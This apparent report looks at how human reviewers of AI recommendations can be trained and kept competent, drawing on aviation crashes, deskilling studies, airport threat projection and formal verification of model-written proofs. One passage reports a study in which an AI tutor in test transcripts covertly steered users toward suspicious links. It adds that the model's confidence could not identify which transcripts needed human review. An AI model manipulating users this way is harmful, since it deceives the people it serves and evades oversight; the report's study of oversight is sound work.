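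On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigator, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

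The aircraft was still flyable, and the airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. None of the three pilots identified the stall, including the captain, who had returned to the cockpit from his rest. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

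The warnings and displays made the problem harder to understand. When the measured speed dropped too low for the computers to treat as valid, the stall warning stopped, so it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the screen, also reappeared at times and showed a command to pull up. The BEA thought this may have made the pilots believe they were doing the right thing.

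The pilots held the required licences and ratings, but the BEA found that the co-pilots had no high-altitude training in handling unreliable airspeed or flying by hand. They lacked practice in working out what state the aircraft was in after the automation stopped, and their certificates didn't show this gap. A radiologist would be in a similar position if an AI tool failed mid-shift and they had rarely read that kind of scan without it.

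European regulators responded with *upset prevention and recovery training*, which teaches pilots to avoid and recover from stalls and other dangerous attitudes. Airlines have had to include it in their training since 2016. Since December 2019, new pilots have also needed a course with at least three hours in a real aeroplane before their first type rating on a two-pilot airliner.

A 2013 US rule, which airlines had to follow by 2019, requires pilots to practise full stalls and unreliable airspeed. Congress had ordered stall training after a different accident, the Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in February 2009, so Air France 447 was not the only cause of the US change. Regulators also had to set new standards for simulators, because many couldn't accurately reproduce how an aircraft behaves in a full stall and could teach pilots the wrong response.

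### Boeing 737 MAX

The crew of Air France 447 misread a situation that pilots could in principle have trained for, but the crew of Lion Air flight 610 had to counter a system that nobody had told them about. Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018.

The system, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the aircraft was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and on this flight that sensor was wrong. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

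Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had accepted that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had a financial reason to want this, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat any unwanted nose-down movement as a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and quickly switch off the motor causing it. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in simulators without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, so the test pilots faced an easier problem than the Lion Air crew did.

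A different Lion Air crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. They switched off the motor and landed safely. Their maintenance report left out important details, including that they had switched off the motor, so the next crew didn't get information that might have saved them.

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the runaway-stabiliser procedure, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. The pilots switched off the stabiliser motor, but at high speed they couldn't move the stabiliser with the hand-operated wheel. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A bulletin had given them the procedure, but they had never practised it with this failure in a simulator.

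When the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, it required every MAX pilot to train in a simulator first. The training included MCAS, false readings from the angle-of-attack sensor and moving the stabiliser by hand. Boeing also changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could no longer keep pushing the nose down after a single event. The software change was probably more important than the training, because it made the failure less likely and easier to counter.

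### Practising emergencies without warning

Pilots often know what will happen in a simulator check. If the rules require an engine failure at take-off, the candidate is ready for one before the aircraft starts to roll. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether pilots who perform well under those conditions also perform well when surprised. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that pilots regularly practise: a stall, a sudden change in the wind near the ground and an engine failure. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as they are usually practised and when they weren't expecting them.

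In the familiar version, the pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways. When the same emergencies came as a surprise, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots. The researchers concluded that pilots got plenty of practice at responding but little at recognising that they needed to respond.

A check can therefore make pilots look more competent than they are if they expect the failure. Similarly, a radiologist who is tested on a set of scans and knows that the AI has missed something in each one might find every cancer but still overlook similar ones in routine work.

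In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) trained twenty pilots to handle control problems in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised the failures in a predictable way, and the other ten practised the same failures in an unpredictable and varied way. All twenty then faced a surprise scenario in which they had to apply what they had learned.

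The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify failures during training, but they understood and handled the surprise scenario better. The groups did not differ significantly on two control tests, so the advantage was probably not due to better general flying skill. An instructor who judged the two courses by trainees' performance during practice might have chosen the wrong one.

This evidence is modest because each group had only ten pilots and the test came soon after the practice. It also covers only one family of problems. The laboratory studies of failing diagnostic aids suggest that people who experience one kind of failure may not become alert to others, so practice probably needs to vary the kind of failure as well as the timing.

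### What EASA proposes for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now writing rules for AI in aviation. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, sorts the systems by how much they do:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions.
- Level 1 helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide.
- Level 2 acts automatically under human oversight.
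- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

Most of the recommendations that a doctor or loan officer reviews would be Level 1 on this scale.

EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and, according to its consultation list, took comments until 10 March 2026. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. These cover Levels 1 and 2 and exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary on a drone website. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the training press, EASA said that certified systems may not keep learning while in operation. Developers have to train them offline and introduce updates through a controlled process. This would help anyone who trains reviewers, because the tool's errors would change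 only after a recorded update.

A second proposal is meant to connect these specifications to the existing aviation rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described the first proposal as part of a two-stage plan, and the second was due in 2026. EASA's list showed no such proposal by late July, and its paper for the September conference didn't mention one. In June, EASA published a draft of its latest concept paper, which is guidance and not a rule. The draft extends the earlier guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

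The missing second proposal matters for training. The first proposal responds to the part of the AI Act that covers the design of high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. Article 26, which requires overseers to be competent, is in a different part. Aviation's own rules govern pilots' training and checks, so these won't change until EASA amends those rules. EASA's plan for the work lists aircrew and training organisations among those affected.

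#### Training, override and loss of skill

The March 2024 concept paper gives the clearest list of what EASA expects from a company that wants approval for an AI system. EASA asks the company to:

- state what training, qualifications and skills it assumes users have;
- make sure the system doesn't create over-reliance;
- identify new competencies that users will need, and deal with any gaps in training;
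- assess the risk that users will lose skills, and reduce it through training.

The first item might have exposed the problem with MCAS, since Boeing would have had to write down what it expected pilots to know and do. But those assumptions would still need testing, and none of these objectives sets a pass mark or requires the company to show that users catch the system's errors. The second item is unrealistic if it means no risk at all. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, indicates that EASA was moving over-reliance from the ethics assessment to the human factors requirements, which seems a better place for it.

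EASA writes that the human role must be "clear and workable" and must include training, alerts, override and recovery, and that placing a person in the loop is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. Recovery is a useful addition to what most laws on oversight require, because Air France's pilots had full control of the aircraft but didn't know what to do with it.

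The same paper says that an AI tool may not need approval itself if its output is fully and independently verified. That is reasonable if the verification is real. As with the FDA's exemption for some medical software, only test results can show that it is.

Pilots' unions want stricter limits on AI. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that might give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), which it wrote with the international pilots' federation, calls for training that preserves core pilot skills. The unions have an interest in keeping pilots' jobs, but heads of training have raised a similar fear of "cognitive erosion", according to Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*.

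That article also reports that EASA's proposal keeps the user responsible at all times. This is fair only while the user can step in. Halldale describes a sublevel of Level 3 in which people can't override the AI's decisions, and EASA's conference paper leaves open who is responsible at that level.

### What medicine and lending can borrow

The type rating is probably the most useful idea to borrow. Even an excellent pilot on one aircraft can't fly another without training on its systems. For radiologists, the equivalent would be the tool-specific part of a certificate in AI review, and a bank could require something similar for each credit model. The radiologists' training would cost far less than a type rating, since much of their work stays the same from one tool to the next.

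The organisation also has to decide when an update is large enough to need new training. The MAX shows the risk of leaving this decision to the supplier, who may want to advertise that customers can switch without new training. A hospital can make the decision by running the old and new versions on its own past cases and comparing their errors.

For radiologists, past scans with known answers come close to a flight simulator, because an old mammogram looks the same on a screen as it did when it was new. Specialties that rely on examining and talking to the patient are harder to simulate, because whoever writes up a case has already done some of the doctor's work by selecting the relevant facts.

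Loan officers are even harder to train than pilots, because a bank can't see whether it was right to decline an applicant the way an instructor can see whether a pilot recovered from a stall. The bank can plant errors in loan files and vary them unpredictably, but this won't teach officers which honest applicants with accurate files will repay.

The format of a pilot's check doesn't transfer well to people who review a model's recommendations. An instructor learns a lot from a single engine failure because they can watch the pilot notice it, control the aircraft, choose a procedure and work with a colleague. An examiner learns much less from watching a reviewer accept or override a recommendation. If a check used two planted errors in each of two sessions a year, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the long run would have about a one-in-eight chance of catching all four. Reviewers therefore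 need to be tested on many more cases than pilots, or have to explain each decision aloud.

False alarms also matter more for reviewers than for pilots. A pilot who takes over from a healthy autopilot may do little harm, but a screening reader who overrides a model's correct all-clear recalls healthy women for more tests. A reviewer's test, unlike a pilot's check, therefore can't consist mostly of failures.

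Some of the protections pilots have don't come from training. A captain has final authority over the flight and can disconnect the autopilot without asking a manager. Pilots also have instruments that don't depend on the autopilot, and they can see within seconds from the aircraft's response whether an action is working. A bank that gave its loan officers simulator-style training without similar authority, evidence and feedback would lack these protections. It is hard to say how much of aviation's safety comes from the checks, since airlines improved their aircraft, procedures and accident investigations over the same decades.

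Hospitals and banks can use a second reviewer, as aviation uses a second pilot, but that reviewer should assess the scan or loan without seeing the model's answer. Pilots can't work this way because they are flying one aircraft together and both need to know what the automation is doing.

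## Keeping reviewers competent after they qualify

A test shows what a reviewer could do on the day they took it, but their competence can later fade in two ways. Their skill at doing the task alone may weaken because the model now does most of the work, and their attention may weaken because the model is so rarely wrong. Practice without the model should help with lost skill, but a reviewer who does the task well alone may still stop looking for the model's errors.

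### Detection rates after AI arrives

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on only some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after the AI was introduced.

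The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

However, the centres also got busier that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggests that the extra workload could explain the result. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they were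 rushing. The drop was also larger at the two centres that started with the highest rates, as would be expected if their rates that autumn had been unusually high by chance.

In the same months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, no better than their rate without it in the autumn. Busier clinics or healthier patients would lower both rates, but so would doctors searching less carefully with or without AI. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

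Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
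| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The result doesn't rule out a modest loss, since the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any skill they lost may return once they stop using it. That wouldn't help reviewers, who keep using the model.

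Some loss of skill may be a reasonable trade. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors who leave the spotting to AI may put more effort into other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

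Switching the AI off may not be enough, though. After the Polish doctors started using AI, they still did nearly half of their examinations without it, yet their detection rate fell. If AI caused that fall, unaided work alone didn't prevent it.

### Which skills pilots kept

Some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display off, yet most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well.

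The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabled the system that would have warned them. Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong. But when the altimeter or the heading indicator failed, about a third didn't visibly check it against the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. Pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because their airlines rehearsed only a few familiar failures.

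Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors. People may keep a skill partly by following along while the automation does the work, but the finding is only a correlation. The researchers also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost.

Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which pilots' thinking skills deteriorated significantly after four months without flying, while their hand-eye skills held up well. Reviewing a model's recommendation is mainly a thinking skill, so reviewers probably need regular practice.

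### Less effort after a few minutes of help

AI help can also affect how hard people try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the two experiments on fractions, some participants could ask a chatbot for the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

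| Last three problems | Had used AI | Had never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, first experiment | 57% | 73% |
| Skipped, first experiment | 20% | 11% |
| Solved, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Skipped, second experiment | 10% | 7% |

The second experiment gives better evidence. In the first, the researchers excluded people who had solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second screened people with a test before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues also report that AI help reduced performance and persistence in reading comprehension.

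Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to multiply fractions. The people without AI had practised on the earlier problems, and those with AI may have been less willing to work once they lost access to it. Participants were also paid the same whether or not they solved anything, while a doctor or loan officer has a reputation to protect. Still, a department whose AI tool fails mid-shift might benefit from having a colleague double-check the first few cases.

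### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even reviewers who have kept their skill may miss errors because errors are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In a typical experiment, people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag, and the researchers vary how many images contain one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original study, by Wolfe and colleagues. In that study, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

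Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), but they told targets from harmless objects about as well (d′). Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift in criterion may be overestimated, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, although many models are wrong less often than that.

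These experiments are about rare targets, not rare mistakes by a model, but a radiologist who checks scans that software has cleared is doing much the same task. The findings probably apply less directly to a loan officer comparing a model's score with an applicant's file.

Because of this effect, reviewers will tend to catch a smaller share of a better model's errors. The table shows the results for the reviewer from the earlier examples, who has a d′ of 1.9. It assumes that missing an error is ten times as bad as a false alarm and that the reviewer always uses the best criterion.

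| Model's error rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors missed per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | 9.9% | 135 |
| 1% | 40% | 1.6% | 60 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 0.04% | 9 |

When errors are rarer, a larger share of the recommendations that look suspicious are right, so this reviewer isn't being careless. The better model still leaves fewer errors in total. But if the developers fixed the obvious errors first, the remaining ones will be harder to recognise, and d′ will fall too.

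Real reviewers may do worse than this because they also stop searching too soon. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies for this that have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at.

Adding extra targets works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the original displays and raised hardly any more false alarms. But further experiments suggested that extra targets only help people find similar-looking ones. A radiologist who gets extra practice on missed lung nodules may therefore become no better at noticing missed fractures.

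Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every image, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that no target was present. A hospital might therefore do better to give its radiologists immediate feedback on planted errors than on each correct acceptance.

### Fake threats in real luggage

Airport security has the most developed system for keeping people alert to rare targets. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the screener sees a message that it was a test and checks the bag again without the fake. A message also appears when the screener misses a fake or reports a threat where the software inserted none (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual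 Screener Performance*).

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically project threat images onto 1% to 4% of bags. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Airports and governments check the results with covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real prohibited items through. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) also requires screeners to requalify periodically.

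Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the fakes also tended to do better in covert tests. This matters because it links scores on fake threats to performance on real objects.

About 100 fakes per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. By the formula they tested, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 fakes per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

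The airport could collect that many because its screeners saw an average of about 1,650 each. A US doctor who reads the legal minimum of 960 mammograms in two years would see only about 28 planted errors at the same rate. Most hospitals and banks would therefore have to use live seeding to monitor the whole team and test individuals separately.

#### When the software points to the wrong place

Screeners also work with software that can mislead them. Explosives detectors draw a frame around anything in a bag that might be a bomb, but sometimes the framed object is harmless and there is a knife elsewhere in the bag. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested how 112 professional screeners handled such cases and analysed data from 99 of them.

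In one group, the detector's false frames appeared only on harmless bags. In the other two groups, all or half of the false frames appeared on bags that had a gun or knife outside the frame. Screeners in those two groups missed knives more often, by about eight percentage points. The effect was less consistent for guns, which are easier to see.

The screeners knew that this could happen and had practised with feedback. They also recognised most of the false frames as false, so they weren't simply trusting the detector. They may have dismissed a false frame and then stopped searching. A radiologist who did the same in a medical test would get credit for rejecting a false mark while missing the cancer beside it. Seeded errors should therefore include some false marks on images that also contain an unmarked problem.

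Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with a frame for a further search, while screeners keep looking for weapons themselves. They expect the effect to be larger at a real checkpoint, because 24% of the bags in their experiment contained a prohibited item.

### The limits of seeding

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors instead of finding real ones. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. A hospital can reduce this problem by using past scans that the model got wrong, but it will need a steady supply of new ones.

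Seeding can also make reviewers too suspicious. Suppose the model in the table is wrong on 1% of cases, and the hospital adds planted errors equal to another 3% of the workload. A reviewer who then behaves as though about 4% of recommendations were wrong will catch about three more real errors per 1,000 cases, but will also reject about 60 more correct recommendations. This does more good than harm only if missing an error is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

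The trade-off would be better if seeding mainly made reviewers search more carefully, as it seems to have done with Becker's students, but it could also be worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. A hospital that starts seeding should therefore track how many correct recommendations its reviewers reject in real cases.

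The extra work of seeding may be hard to justify if reviewers need to see many planted targets. Planted targets made up one in six displays in Becker's experiment, compared with about one in 34 bags at the European airport. The lower rate is enough for measuring performance but may be too low to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each mammogram. A service that already has two readers may therefore gain little from seeding.

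Planted errors must also be harmless if the reviewer misses them. An airport can add a fake bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag because missing it doesn't affect the passenger. A fake all-clear on a real patient's scan could delay treatment, so hospitals should plant complete past cases instead and keep them out of the patients' records.

### A maintenance schedule

The schedule below is for a hospital whose radiologists use the same AI tool every day. A bank could adapt it by using invented loan applications.

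| What to do | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Every month, each reviewer reads 20 past cases without the model and then sees the answers | Pilots' thinking skills fade without practice; evidence of deskilling in doctors is mixed | The number, the interval and the assumption that this preserves skill |
| Past cases with planted errors make up about 3% of live work, with immediate feedback | Airport scores predict covert tests; extra targets help people find similar ones | That this works for AI recommendations, and that 3% is enough |
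| Before a new version of the model goes live, reviewers take a test built from its own errors | Practice on one kind of error may not help with another | How large a change requires a test |
| Reviewers who fall below the pass mark get training and a retest, and stop reviewing alone until they pass | The EU requires extra training for airport screeners with low scores | The pass mark, and suspending people from review |

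As in the qualifying test, the planted cases should include correct recommendations that look wrong. The hospital should also keep each person's unaided scores separate from their scores with the model. If someone's unaided score falls, they need practice at reading. If it holds steady but they miss more of the model's errors, they probably need practice at reviewing.

A few missed errors are not enough to justify suspending a reviewer. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run still has about a 6% chance of missing at least three out of five errors. If a department of 50 such reviewers suspended everyone who missed that many, it would lose about three good reviewers in every round. It is fairer to give reviewers who do poorly a longer test, and to suspend those who fail it.

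Some reasons to stop a reviewer from working alone don't depend on a test score. A reviewer who approves recommendations without opening the images should stop reviewing at once, whatever their hit rate. Someone returning after a long absence should requalify before working alone. As a precedent, US aviation rules limit pilots who fly on instruments to six months' inactivity.

If all the reviewers' scores fall in the same month, the hospital should look for a cause other than the reviewers, such as a software update, a new scanner or a heavier caseload. If the model has started making a kind of error that nobody could see, the hospital should suspend the model, because retraining 50 radiologists won't help.

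## Reviewing a model that knows more than the reviewer

A radiologist who can read a scan without help can compare their own reading with the model's. Reviewers who can't solve the problems the model solves have no answer of their own to compare. If the model is right on 99% of those problems, a reviewer who rejects an answer because it looks odd will usually be wrong, but one who accepts every answer adds nothing. To be useful, these reviewers must be able to recognise a wrong answer without knowing how to find the right one.

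### Checking an answer without producing it

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Reviewers can't check a forecast this way. If a model predicts that a borrower will default within five years, nothing in the file can prove it right or wrong, so a reviewer can judge the prediction only by making their own.

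Many recommendations combine parts the reviewer can check with parts the reviewer can't. For example, a doctor reviewing a treatment plan can recalculate the dose from the patient's weight, but can't confirm that the patient will respond to the drug.

| What the model supplies | What the reviewer can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation from a document | Whether the document contains it and whether it supports the claim | Whether another page contradicts it |
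| A calculation | The inputs and the arithmetic | Whether it was the right calculation to do |
| A machine-checked proof | Whether the statement proved is the intended one | Whether its assumptions hold in the real world |
| A forecast | The facts behind it | Whether it will come true |

A competent reviewer of such a model can do the checks in the second column and knows that they don't cover the whole recommendation.

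### Court files with cited evidence

Reviewers can improve on a model that is more accurate than they are if the model shows them where to look. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The county's court reviews up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The files in the study averaged 55 pages.

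The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether a request meets each of seven legal requirements, such as sworn evidence for the date of the last payment. It quotes the passages behind each recommendation once the software has confirmed that they appear in the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant, and had up to ten minutes per case.

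Students working alone were less accurate than the assistant on all seven requirements, by one to nine percentage points. Students who used the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate on average than those working alone, and about 26% faster. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few that students working alone had avoided.

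On the date of last payment, students with the assistant caught 31 of 32 defects and wrongly rejected about 23 valid requests, while those without it caught 29 defects and wrongly rejected about 42. Since students with the assistant caught more defects, they weren't just more willing to approve requests. The results for other requirements are less certain because defects were rare. For the debtor's address, students caught 12 of 19 defects with the assistant and 13 without it.

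This is good evidence that citations help, and it fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations are useful when they let people verify the answer. But the students could have found the evidence themselves with enough time. The research assistants who established the correct answers took about 14 minutes per case. The model's advantage was in searching, so the study doesn't show that people can oversee a model whose reasoning they can't follow.

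Genuine quotations can also mislead. For each question, the assistant retrieved only four or ten pages of the file. If a page it didn't retrieve gives a different payment date, the recommendation may be wrong even though every quotation is accurate. A test for these reviewers should include such cases, because someone who checks only the quotations will miss the error.

### Questions the reviewer can't answer

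People add much less when they lack the knowledge to answer and can't check quickly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 400 online fact-checkers with GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The questions covered specialist knowledge, factual research, long documents and signs of deception by an AI.

| | Correct answers |
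|---|---|
| People (majority answer) | 49.9% |
| Model | 68.9% |
| Best combination of the two | 69.3% |

The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have been right about 78% of the time. When the researchers chose between them based on how confident each was, accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than the model's alone, which could easily be due to chance.

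They also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. When the model's preferred answer was right, seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points. When that answer was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

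This comparison used only 122 questions, so it can't rule out that the display helped people catch a few errors. But most of the benefit came from adopting the model's correct answers, which an organisation could get without paying a reviewer.

People did better at spotting some kinds of deception. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor either behaved normally or secretly tried to get the user to do something, such as click a suspicious link. People judged 83.3% of these transcripts correctly and the model 81.7%. People were good at detecting social manipulation, but the model was better at detecting technical threats. Across the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it couldn't be used to decide which transcripts needed human review.

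Breaking questions into smaller parts, another common suggestion, had mixed results. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages and lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science, though each figure comes from a small number of questions. It didn't help detect deception. The model split conversations by topic, such as gardening advice, and none of its sub-questions addressed whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

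The participants weren't specialists, and a physicist would probably catch more of the model's errors in physics. But a stronger model would make fewer errors, and the remaining ones might be harder for anyone to catch.

### When a computer checks the proof

In some fields, a computer can do most of the checking. In *formal verification*, someone writes a precise mathematical statement about a program, such as that it never crashes, and a proof of that statement. A small piece of software called a proof checker reads the proof and rejects any invalid step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is therefore an ideal job for language models, because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense that the checker will reject.

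In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source software libraries, written by Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that such work had previously taken experts years. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, indicates their length. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 17 years to read them.

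Somebody has to read what the proofs guarantee, even if nobody reads the proofs themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) summarises the guarantee that a program built from one of these libraries, if started at one of 239 specified points, will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a particular type of chip running Linux, and only to programs that do one thing at a time.

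This guarantee is valuable, but it doesn't rule out other bugs, such as an image library displaying the wrong picture. A reviewer deciding whether to use a library therefore has to ask whether "never crashes" is the property they need. Anthropic based the statements on the libraries' existing tests, so the reviewer can compare the statements with those tests, which are much shorter than the proofs.

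Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof checker can't check whether the mathematical model matches the real program or whether the statement expresses what people want. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts. Their best example starts with the mistaken claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9.

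A model translating a false claim about a number x, where 3^x = 5, into formal language added the condition that x is a natural number, such as 0, 1 or 2. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic an impossible assumption implies anything, so the false claim became provable and a checker would accept the proof. A reviewer who can't write a proof could still catch this by asking for one value of x that meets the conditions.

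Such mistranslations seem to be common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics passed the software's basic checks, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

Reviewing a model's work is easier when there is already a trusted statement of what the work should achieve. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a 13-million-line proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. The theorem fits on one line, and software confirmed that Claude's statement of it matched the one in the main community library of formal mathematics. Most software, by contrast, has no agreed statement of everything it should do. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people still need to examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker.

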